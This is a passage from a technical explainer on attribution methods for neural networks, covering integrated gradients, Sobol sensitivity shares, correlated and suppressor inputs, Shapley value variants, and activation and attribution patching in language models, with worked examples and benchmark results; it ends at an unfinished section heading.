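The baseline should represent the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and a zero embedding for text models, and point out that one can usually find a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. But an input that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so a black baseline gives black objects an attribution of zero, just as gradient times input does.

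Using the average input as the baseline can also be misleading, although it may seem more neutral. In the three-input example, the average of x1 is 1, and raising x1 above 1 doesn't change the output. With this baseline, an input of x1 = 2 gets an attribution of 0 and an input of x1 = 0 gets −1, which makes 0 look unusual and 2 look normal, although they are equally common. The output at the average input is 1, whereas the average output is 0.5.

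Expected gradients instead draws the baseline at random from the data, computes integrated gradients from it, and averages over many draws. For x1 = 2, half the baselines have x1 = 0 and give an attribution of 1, and the other half have x1 = 2 and give 0, so the average is 0.5. For x1 = 0, the average is −0.5. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that, with random baselines, the attributions add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. If the baselines come from the data, the attributions therefore explain the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

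In this example, dividing an input's mean squared attribution over the data by the output variance gives exactly its Sobol share, which is 0.25/0.26 ≈ 96% for x1 and 0.01/0.26 ≈ 4% for x2. This holds whenever the inputs are independent and the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. Interactions break the equality because the way their effect is divided among the inputs depends on the path.

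Both ends of the path are now real inputs, but the points between them usually are not. The midpoint between two photographs, for instance, is a blend of both. In the example, all of x1's attribution comes from values between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. This matters less for the total attribution, which depends only on the endpoints, than for how the method divides it among the features.

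Summing gradients along a path can still make a large difference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for scoring the attention heads and other components of language models, using a benchmark where higher scores are better. A single gradient multiplied by the activation scored 0.14 on all four arithmetic tasks, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20 and expected gradients between 0.77 and 1.18. On four tasks about matching verbs to their subjects, however, the three methods scored almost the same. It may therefore be hard to predict whether a single gradient will work well on a given task. The paper's own method, which learns which components to keep, scored higher than all three on every task.

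### Sobol shares of neural networks

Researchers have applied Sobol's method directly to small networks. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) uses first-order and total shares to examine how a network that controls part of a turbulence simulation responds to motion at different length scales. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) analysed a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. Using 65,536 sample points, they found that glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order shares. They then trained new networks on subsets of the inputs. Accuracy on test patients was about 80% with those three inputs and insulin, and about 69% with the other four, compared with 82.5% for the original network.

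The retraining supports the ranking, but it tests which inputs contain useful information, not which ones the original network used. The method also assumes independent inputs, which is doubtful for measurements such as glucose and insulin. Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible to apply to larger image networks, where they used small changes to individual pixels instead.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) make Sobol analysis manageable for image networks by studying regions instead of pixels. They divide a photograph into an 11 by 11 grid and give each of the 121 regions a random number between 0 and 1, which determines how far the region fades towards a plain colour. These numbers are the inputs to the Sobol analysis and are independent by design. With N = 32, they run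 the network 32 × 123 = 3,936 times per photograph. This took 6.4 seconds on their hardware, compared with 0.03 seconds for a plain gradient.

To test the results, Fel and colleagues greyed out the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. A faster fall gives a lower score on this test, which is better.

| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Total Sobol shares |
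|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.174 | 0.123 | 0.121 |
| VGG16 | 0.134 | 0.095 | 0.109 |
| EfficientNet | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.107 |

Sobol shares did better than plain gradients on all four networks, though only barely on EfficientNet. Integrated gradients did better than Sobol shares on three of the four. The main advantage of the Sobol method here is that it needs only the network's outputs, so it works on models available only through a web service.

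Comparing the first-order and total shares can also reveal interactions. In a photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears affected the network's output mainly in combination with an eye. However, these shares describe variation among faded copies of one photograph rather than among real photographs, and an input far from its baseline can still be unrealistic.

The size of the change mattered even more for text. Fel and colleagues adapted the Sobol method to film reviews by randomly removing about half the words at a time. On the language model BERT, the total shares scored 0.662 in a similar deletion test, where lower is better, while removing one word at a time scored 0.531. When they removed far fewer words at once, the Sobol method improved to 0.527. A review missing half its words is probably too different from a normal one to show which words matter in the original.

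Another way to save computation is to fit a simpler model to the network's outputs and calculate the shares from that. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fits a polynomial, whose coefficients give the shares directly. The results depend on how closely the polynomial matches the network.

Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, use existing samples instead of the special tables of inputs. They sort the samples into bins by the value of one input and measure how much the output varies within each bin. If the output varies much less within the bins than it does overall, the input has a large first-order share. The same samples can be used for every input, however many there are. The method doesn't require control over the inputs, but without that control it could not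 tell x3 from x1 in the three-input example.

Portone and colleagues applied this method to a network's weights instead of its data inputs. They simulated analogue computer chips, which store each weight with a random error, to find out which weights need the most precision. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 174,128 weights, the errors reduced average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. After 750,000 simulated sets of errors, 1,205 weights had shares clearly above the noise. These shares added up to 0.28, most of it from a single layer.

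Such totals are unreliable, because small estimation errors add up over many inputs. In a smaller network for analysing satellite images, the shares of 209 of the 10,696 weights added up to 0.97. Portone and colleagues consider this probably too high, since it would leave almost nothing for interactions. Their method also estimates only first-order shares, so a weight that matters mainly in combination with others can get a low share.

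Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied a similar formula to the internal components of two language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They replaced a component's output on one prompt with its output on a similar prompt, then divided the mean squared change in the model's answer score by twice the variance of that score. Each task used 500 pairs of prompts. On factual questions, the block of ordinary units in GPT-2's first layer ranked first in importance among the model's 24 components by this measure, but thirteenth by a method based on gradients.

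Activations inside a model depend on one another, so these values only approximate true Sobol shares. A true share cannot exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a warning that the replacement may have put the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches, or that the estimate may be too noisy. No component's value exceeded 1 on the factual questions, but the first attention layer's did on a task of continuing repeated sequences, and they excluded that layer from their interpretation.

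## When inputs vary together

Sobol's method requires independent inputs, so the calculations so far have left out x3. The first-order and total shares are still well defined for correlated inputs, but they no longer divide up the variance in the same way. An input can get a large share even if it has no effect on the network's output, and the share can be zero for an input that the output depends on.

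### Sharing the variance between two copies

In f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2, x1 has a first-order share of 96% and x2 has a share of 4%. But x3 always equals x1, so knowing x3 explains as much as knowing x1, and its first-order share is also 96%. The three shares add up to 196%.

The total shares of x1 and x3 are both zero, because the value of each can be worked out from the other inputs. The total shares therefore add up to only 4%, all of it from x2.

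Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's earnings among its members, offer a compromise. To divide variance, we learn the inputs one at a time in a random order and credit each with the extra variance it explains. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over all orders. In half the orders, x1 comes before x3 and gets 96% of the credit, and in the other half it gets none. The Shapley effects are therefore 48% for x1, 48% for x3 and 4% for x2, which add up to 100%.

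Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, analyze an example in which a second input is an imperfect copy of the first, with correlation ρ between them. The output equals the first input, which is normally distributed, and the function does not use the second.

| Measure | Used input | Unused input | Values at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order share | 1 | ρ² | 100% and 81% |
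| Total share | 1 − ρ² | 0 | 19% and 0% |
| Shapley effect | 1 − ρ²/2 | ρ²/2 | 59.5% and 40.5% |

The total share of the unused input, x3, is correctly zero at every correlation. However, the total share of the used input also falls to zero as the copy becomes perfect. Only the function itself can then distinguish the two inputs, for example through its gradient with respect to x3, which is zero everywhere.

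Shapley effects usually lie between the first-order and total shares, but Iooss and Prieur found exceptions. Suppose the output is x1 + x2·x3, where all three inputs are standard normal and only x1 and x3 are correlated, with ρ² = 0.5. Then x3 has a first-order share of 25%, a total share of 25% and a Shapley effect of 29%, because the Shapley effect includes credit for both the correlation and the interaction.

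*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls the credit given to an unused input "Shapley's joke" and proposes another way of dividing the variance that gives such inputs zero. The paper accepts that the credit can be useful for deciding which uncertainty to reduce first. For example, if x1 is expensive to measure, a cheap measurement of x3 would reduce the uncertainty just as much.

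### An input that only removes noise

The opposite case is an input that the network uses although it has no correlation with the output. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors that record brain activity. One picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the disturbance:

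u = s + d

v = d

A network can recover the signal exactly by computing f = u − v. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both inputs look equally important. But if the heartbeat is independent of the signal, v has zero covariance with the output. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is zero if neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Statisticians call an input like v a suppressor.

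Suppose s and d are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4. Here is how the measures compare for the two copies and the two sensors:

| Input | Average gradient | Covariance with output | First-order share | Total share | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (used, has a copy) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| x3 (unused copy) | 0 | 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| u (signal and noise) | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 60% |
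| v (noise only) | −1 | 0 | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The covariance and the first-order share miss v, and the total share misses x1. Only the gradient correctly identifies which inputs each function uses.

The gradient for v also describes learned behaviour. Because u and v are not perfectly correlated, a network with the wrong weight on v would make errors on the training data. The best possible prediction from u alone explains 20% of the variance of s, while u and v together explain all of it. For x1 and x3, by contrast, the data determine only their combined effect, and the zero gradient for x3 is a property of this particular function.

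A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two channels have correlated noise, but only the first channel's average differs between the two classes. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the classifier's combination.

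### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights of a linear model a filter. A filter specifies how to combine the inputs to extract the signal. A pattern specifies how strongly the extracted signal appears in each input. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, and w is the list of weights, then up to a scale factor

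pattern = Σ·w = Cov(x, f)

For the two sensors, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), because u has a variance of 1 + 4 and shares the disturbance with v. Multiplying Σ by the filter (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 for u and 4 − 4 = 0 for v. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly shows that the brain signal reaches only the first sensor. A filter and its pattern are proportional if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but real brain recordings rarely meet this condition.

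Whether the filter or the pattern is useful depends on the task. An engineer building a device that paralysed patients control with their brain activity needs a good filter. A surgeon who wants to know where a brain function is located needs a pattern, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter.

As evidence about learning, the filter describes the operation the network carries out, including any noise removal. The pattern describes which inputs rise and fall with the result, so it would leave out the subtraction of v and include x3.

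Patterns do have one clear advantage over gradients in that they contain nothing from off-data directions. Adding c·(x3 − x1) to the three-input function changes its average gradient to (0.5 − c, 10, c). Multiplying this gradient by Σ, the covariance matrix of the inputs, gives (0.5, 0.001, 0.5) for every c, because x3 − x1 never varies in the data. Projecting a gradient onto the data surface also removes off-data directions, but multiplying by Σ then scales each remaining direction by how much the data vary along it.

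Brain researchers now use patterns with nonlinear models as well. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses brain imaging to predict behaviour from the connections between brain regions. To interpret the model, the researchers calculate the covariance between each connection and the predicted score, which requires only the model's inputs and outputs.

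### Tests with suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on an image version of the sensor example. They made synthetic images by adding together a pattern that depended on the class, a distractor pattern that did not, and random noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and checked whether each method highlighted only pixels statistically related to the class. Most methods, including the popular LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish these pixels from suppressors.

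In their medical example, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

Wilming and colleagues therefore propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. This requirement is reasonable for explaining the disease, but it seems wrong for explaining the model, because the model uses the patient's sex. Likewise, a method that gives v a score of zero in f = u − v would fail to predict what happens if the second sensor breaks.

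*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes further mistakes that suppressors can cause. Someone who wants to change a real-world outcome may try changing a suppressor, which will not affect the outcome. An auditor may find that a protected attribute influences a model and suspect discrimination, when the model is only using the attribute to remove unwanted variation from other inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) aims to reduce the scores that suppressors receive in explanations of nonlinear models.

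### Stein's lemma

For a linear function, the covariance of each input with the output is exactly Σ times the gradient. Charles Stein found that if the inputs are normally distributed, the same holds for nonlinear functions once we average the gradient over the data:

Cov(x, f) = Σ · (average of ∇f)

*Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) requires the function to have a derivative almost everywhere and the derivatives to have finite averages. ReLU networks satisfy both conditions.

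The proof is short for a single normal input x with mean m and variance σ². The slope of the normal density p(x) is −(x − m)·p(x)/σ². The covariance of x and f(x) is the integral of (x − m)·f(x)·p(x), so it equals −σ² times the integral of f(x) times the slope of p. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign, leaving σ² times the average derivative of f. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x is standard normal, the covariance is the average of x⁴, which is 3, and the average derivative is the average of 3x², which is also 3.

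If Σ has an inverse, we can solve for the average gradient:

average of ∇f = Σ⁻¹ · Cov(x, f)

The right-hand side is also the formula for the coefficients of a multiple linear regression, which predicts the output from all the inputs at once. If the inputs are normally distributed, a regression on enough data therefore recovers the network's signed average gradient without backpropagation, however nonlinear the network is. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) stresses that this is an average, not the gradient at any one point.

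Regressing the output on each input separately does not give the correct gradient when the inputs vary together. For the two sensors, multiple regression gives the correct gradient, (1, −1). Separate regressions give 1/5 for u and 0 for v, because each one leaves out the other sensor.

The lemma assumes that the inputs are normally distributed. *High-dimensional Varying Index Coefficient Models via Stein's Identity* (2018) uses a version that covers other smooth distributions but requires the derivative of their log density. That derivative is hard to estimate when there are many inputs, and it does not exist for data with only a few distinct values. For example, when x1 is always 0 or 2, the function ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − 1.5) has an average derivative of zero but a regression slope of 0.5.

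Exact copies cause another problem, because Σ then has no inverse. In the three-input example, a regression can establish that the coefficients of x1 and x3 add up to 0.5, but not how to divide this sum between them. (The choice between regression and averaged derivatives also arises for readouts of language models.)

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A regression coefficient reduces an input's effect to a single slope, but a plot can show how the effect changes over the input's range. The most common such plot is the partial dependence plot. Its height at a value z is the average output after setting the input to z in every row of the data and leaving the other inputs unchanged. A marginal plot averages the outputs over only the rows where the input is already close to z.

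*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes how partial dependence plots and marginal plots can both mislead when inputs are correlated. A partial dependence plot can evaluate the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. A marginal plot avoids those combinations, but it includes the effects of other inputs that vary with the one being plotted.

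Apley's alternative is to accumulate local effects. One divides the range of the input into intervals and finds the rows that fall in each. For every such row, one moves the input to the two ends of its interval, keeps the other inputs at their real values, and takes the difference:

effect in an interval = mean of [f(upper end, other inputs) − f(lower end, other inputs)]

Adding these effects from the lowest interval upwards gives a curve, which one then shifts so that its average over the data is zero.

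To compare the three plots, take two inputs, a and b, that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are almost equal in every row, as in one of Apley's examples. Let the function be

f = a + 10·ReLU(b − a − 0.5)

The second term is zero on all the data, because b never exceeds a by as much as 0.5. If we ignore the tiny differences between a and b, and leave out the final shift, the curves have these heights:

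| Curve | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on a | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marginal plot for a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accumulated local effect of a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partial dependence on b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Marginal plot for b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accumulated local effect of b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial dependence on a starts high because it combines a = 0 with values of b up to 1. The marginal plot for b rises only because a rises with b. The accumulated local effects correctly show that, near the data, the output rises with a and does not depend on b.

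Accumulated local effects also take less computation than partial dependence. With 1,000 rows and 20 intervals, they need 2,000 runs of the model for each input, while partial dependence at 20 values needs 20,000.

Accumulated local effects are related to averaged gradients. As the intervals shrink, the effect in each one approaches the average signed derivative over its rows, multiplied by the interval's width. The method therefore has the same weakness as gradients when two inputs are exact copies. If a and b were always equal, adding 1,000·(b − a) to f would add 1,000 to the slope of the curve for b.

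Gaps in the data also cause problems. In the three-input example, an interval must stretch from 0 to 2 to connect the two values of x1, so the method would test x1 = 2 with x3 = 0, a combination that never occurs. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, chooses its 20 intervals by quantiles, which makes them narrow where data are plentiful and wide where data are scarce. This reduces the noise, but the largest steps then occur where there are the fewest real neighbours.

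*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds an importance score from accumulated local effects curves. It is motivated by the often drastic difference between scores based on marginal distributions and those based on conditional distributions when inputs are correlated. This difference has also led to a long dispute over Shapley values.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

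Shapley values can explain a single prediction as well as divide up variance. The calculation starts from the average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. Averaging these changes over all orders gives attributions that add up to the prediction minus the average output.

The dispute is about how to fill in the inputs that are still unknown. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values draw them from the data without regard to the known inputs. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values draw them from cases that match the known inputs.

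In the three-input example, consider the input x1 = x3 = 2 with x2 = 0. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. With marginal values, revealing x1 raises the expected output by 0.5, and revealing x3 changes nothing. With conditional values, whichever of the two comes first reveals the other and takes all the credit. Adding 1,000·(x3 − x1) to the function changes the marginal values completely:

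| Function | Marginal values of x1 and x3 | Conditional values of x1 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| f + 1,000·(x3 − x1) | −999.5 and 1,000 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values, using an example much like the first row. An applicant's real income may depend on age and education, but anyone can change the income entered into the program and leave the other entries alone. The entries cause the program's output, so an explanation of the program should describe what happens when someone changes them. The original definition of SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values, uses conditional averages, which its software approximated with marginal ones for convenience. Janzing and colleagues think the definition should have used marginal averages too.

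Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values, objecting that marginal values depend on how a model responds to inputs it was never trained on. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. Its conditional values remained similar to the original network's.

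The marginal value of zero correctly describes the effect of changing the entry for sex, which would not alter the new network's predictions. But the network can infer sex from other inputs, so its decisions can still differ between men and women in nearly the same way as before. An auditor looking for such differences would miss them by relying on the marginal value alone.

Another of their experiments is harder for supporters of marginal values to answer. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy copies of a single hidden value of 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier, and a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional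 values failed much less often. The marginal procedure combines features from different data points, which breaks the agreement between features and creates new outliers.

Conditional values have the opposite limitation and may reveal more about the data than about the model. Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches perfect predictions, its conditional values come to depend only on how well each input predicts the outcome. They confirmed this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every subset of ten inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input agreed with its conditional value in a single fixed model. Two equally accurate models that used different inputs would therefore get the same explanation.

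*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and supports each side with an experiment. In one, the researchers took a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the highest-ranked ones to their average. Predicted risk fell much further with marginal rankings than with conditional ones. This was almost certain, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

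In the second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. Conditional values recovered more of these genes than marginal values did when the model was trained to use as few inputs as possible. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit to the others. Marginal values can give a similar result if the model is trained to spread its weights over correlated genes.

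The paper also shows that conditional values can depend on which inputs one includes in the explanation. A model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When the researchers added body mass index to the explanation, it received a nonzero score even though the model did not use it, and the scores of the other inputs fell. Scoring unused inputs in this way could help detect a model that relies on substitutes for a forbidden attribute, but simpler methods can also do that.

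Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require a model of how the inputs depend on one another, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that intervenes on inputs but uses only realistic combinations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which inputs affect others to separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs. This would help with a pair like x1 and x3, but the knowledge has to come from outside the data.

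### What attributions cannot determine

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many attribution methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, cannot reliably be used to answer simple questions about how a model responds near a given data point, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. This limitation does not depend on correlation between inputs.

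The reason is easiest to see with one input, a baseline of 0 and a prediction at x = 1. Consider two functions:

f_up = x

f_down = 1.5·x − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so integrated gradients gives an attribution of 1 in both cases. The derivative at x = 1 distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness, with the average output over the baseline as the reference, and a form of linearity. This linearity requires that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. For any two ways a model might respond to an input within some range of its current value, there are two models that respond in these ways and give the input the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot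 guarantee doing better than guessing at which of the two responses the model has.

The proof requires that the baseline include values outside this range, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks do. A method is considered successful only if it works for every possible model. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so the theorem does not show whether attributions work for most of them.

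Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed an input by up to 10% of its range and checked how well each method predicted whether raising the input increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, where the researchers changed single pixels, every method performed close to chance.

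The theorem does not apply to conditional Shapley values, which lack the required linearity when inputs are correlated, and the paper leaves them to future work. In the three-input example, the function contains no term in x3, so linearity would require x3 to have an attribution of zero, but its conditional value is 0.25. Falling outside the theorem does not make conditional values better at predicting the effect of changing one input alone, since changing x3 here would have no effect.

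To find out whether changing several inputs together can change the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes of interest. In one of their examples, a watermark covers ten pixels of an image, and they ask whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can never change faster than the input does, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

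## Replacing internal activations and the gradient shortcut

Researchers who study language models also test changes by running the model, but they usually make the changes inside it. They replace the activation of one component, such as a single unit or an attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer), and then recompute the later layers.

### Copying one activation between two runs

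Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:", which a model should complete with Spain and China. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the first prompt and record a score, such as the log probability of "Spain".
2. Run the second prompt and store the component's activation, a′.
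3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the component's own activation, a, with a′ and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Subtract the first score from the new one.

If the score falls sharply, the model's output depended on information about the city carried by that component. The third step must be repeated for each component, so testing N components takes N + 2 forward passes. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, computes 2.7 billion unit activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

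Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching. It treats the score S as a function of one activation and replaces this function with its best linear approximation at a:

S(a′) − S(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇S(a)

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass on the first prompt gives every gradient, so the total is three passes regardless of the number of components. The formula resembles gradient times input, except that it measures the change from an activation on a real prompt instead of from zero.

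### Saturation and cancellation

The three-input example, f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2, shows how the approximation can fail. At x1 = 2 the gradient with respect to x1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change when we copy in x1 = 0 from another run, but the output falls by 1.

The gradient predicts no change in the output because its predicted effects along two paths cancel. On the direct path, lowering x1 by 2 lowers the output by 2, as the gradient predicts. On the other path, the internal unit's activation falls from 1 to 0, which raises the output by 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 2 on this path because it does not account for the unit stopping at zero. This error hides the output's actual fall of 1.

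Kramár and colleagues found both problems in language models. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a list of numbers from one position, the query, with lists from other positions, the keys. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how well that key matches the query relative to the other keys. Lowering s from 6 to −2 reduces the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, but the gradient at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.02.

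The first correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after replacing a query or key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. The second correction repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute estimates. If the effect through one layer cancels the rest, blocking that layer stops the cancellation. In the example, blocking the internal unit gives an estimate of −2, which is too large, but the effect of x1 is no longer hidden.

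Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the components by estimated effect, measured their true effects by patching them in that order, and counted the passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative, including patching random groups of components. With the corrections, it found important components that the plain version had ranked far too low. Of the three units that gained most from the second correction, two had direct effects on the output 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce, while the third had no direct effect.

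### How close the estimates come

A method can rank components well even if its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) also measured the error in these estimates. They averaged it over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error of attribution patching was between 7% and 69%.

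If δ is the change in activation, a′ − a, and H is the table of second derivatives of the score, the error is

½ · δᵀHδ + a remainder

One more backward pass computes the first term, which can then be added to the estimate. If the change is too large for this to work, one can divide it into steps and correct each step. The table shows the remaining error on two tasks. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In the fact task, it must recall a fact, and the second prompt replaces one word with a random one.

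| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

A single correction made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse on the name task, and no version was accurate on facts. Errors of this size can change which components a researcher investigates. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. With the correction, it ranked 12th.

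*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass instead. It holds attention weights, normalisation divisors and the gates in activation functions fixed, much as Golden's detached Jacobian does, and still needs only three passes. Over 100 pairs of prompts for the name task, its estimates for the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

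The frozen slope predicted small changes less accurately, but the Swish function, x·s(x), suggests why it can do better here. Replacing x = 1 with 0 lowers the output by 0.731. The frozen slope of 0.731 predicts this exactly, while the true derivative predicts a fall of 0.928. The frozen slope is the average slope between 0 and x, so it suits large replacements that bring the activation close to zero.

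### When the approximation beats the exact measurement

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, compare the circuits that different methods find. A circuit is a subset of the connections between components. To test one, they replace the activations on all other connections with those from a contrasting prompt, and compute

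faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of full model − score with everything replaced)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a lower average is better. For another network, whose circuit is known, the benchmark measures how well a method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the others. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

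| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2, but elsewhere it did far worse than attribution patching, which approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples for it, and it tests one connection at a time, while a circuit test replaces many at once. The second reason applies equally to attribution patching, so the smaller sample seems the more likely explanation. In a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well,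 according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

Integrated gradients had the best results overall. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that it outperforms a single gradient because it handles saturation. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modified gradients of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored higher on the benchmark than any other attribution method. In Llama 3.1 8B, these gradients also found better circuits for matching verbs to subjects than integrated gradients did in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

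Gradient shortcuts don't work for every task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with brackets, first tried attribution patching on connections. The resulting circuits were not faithful enough, so the researchers used exact patching instead.

### Choosing the replacement value

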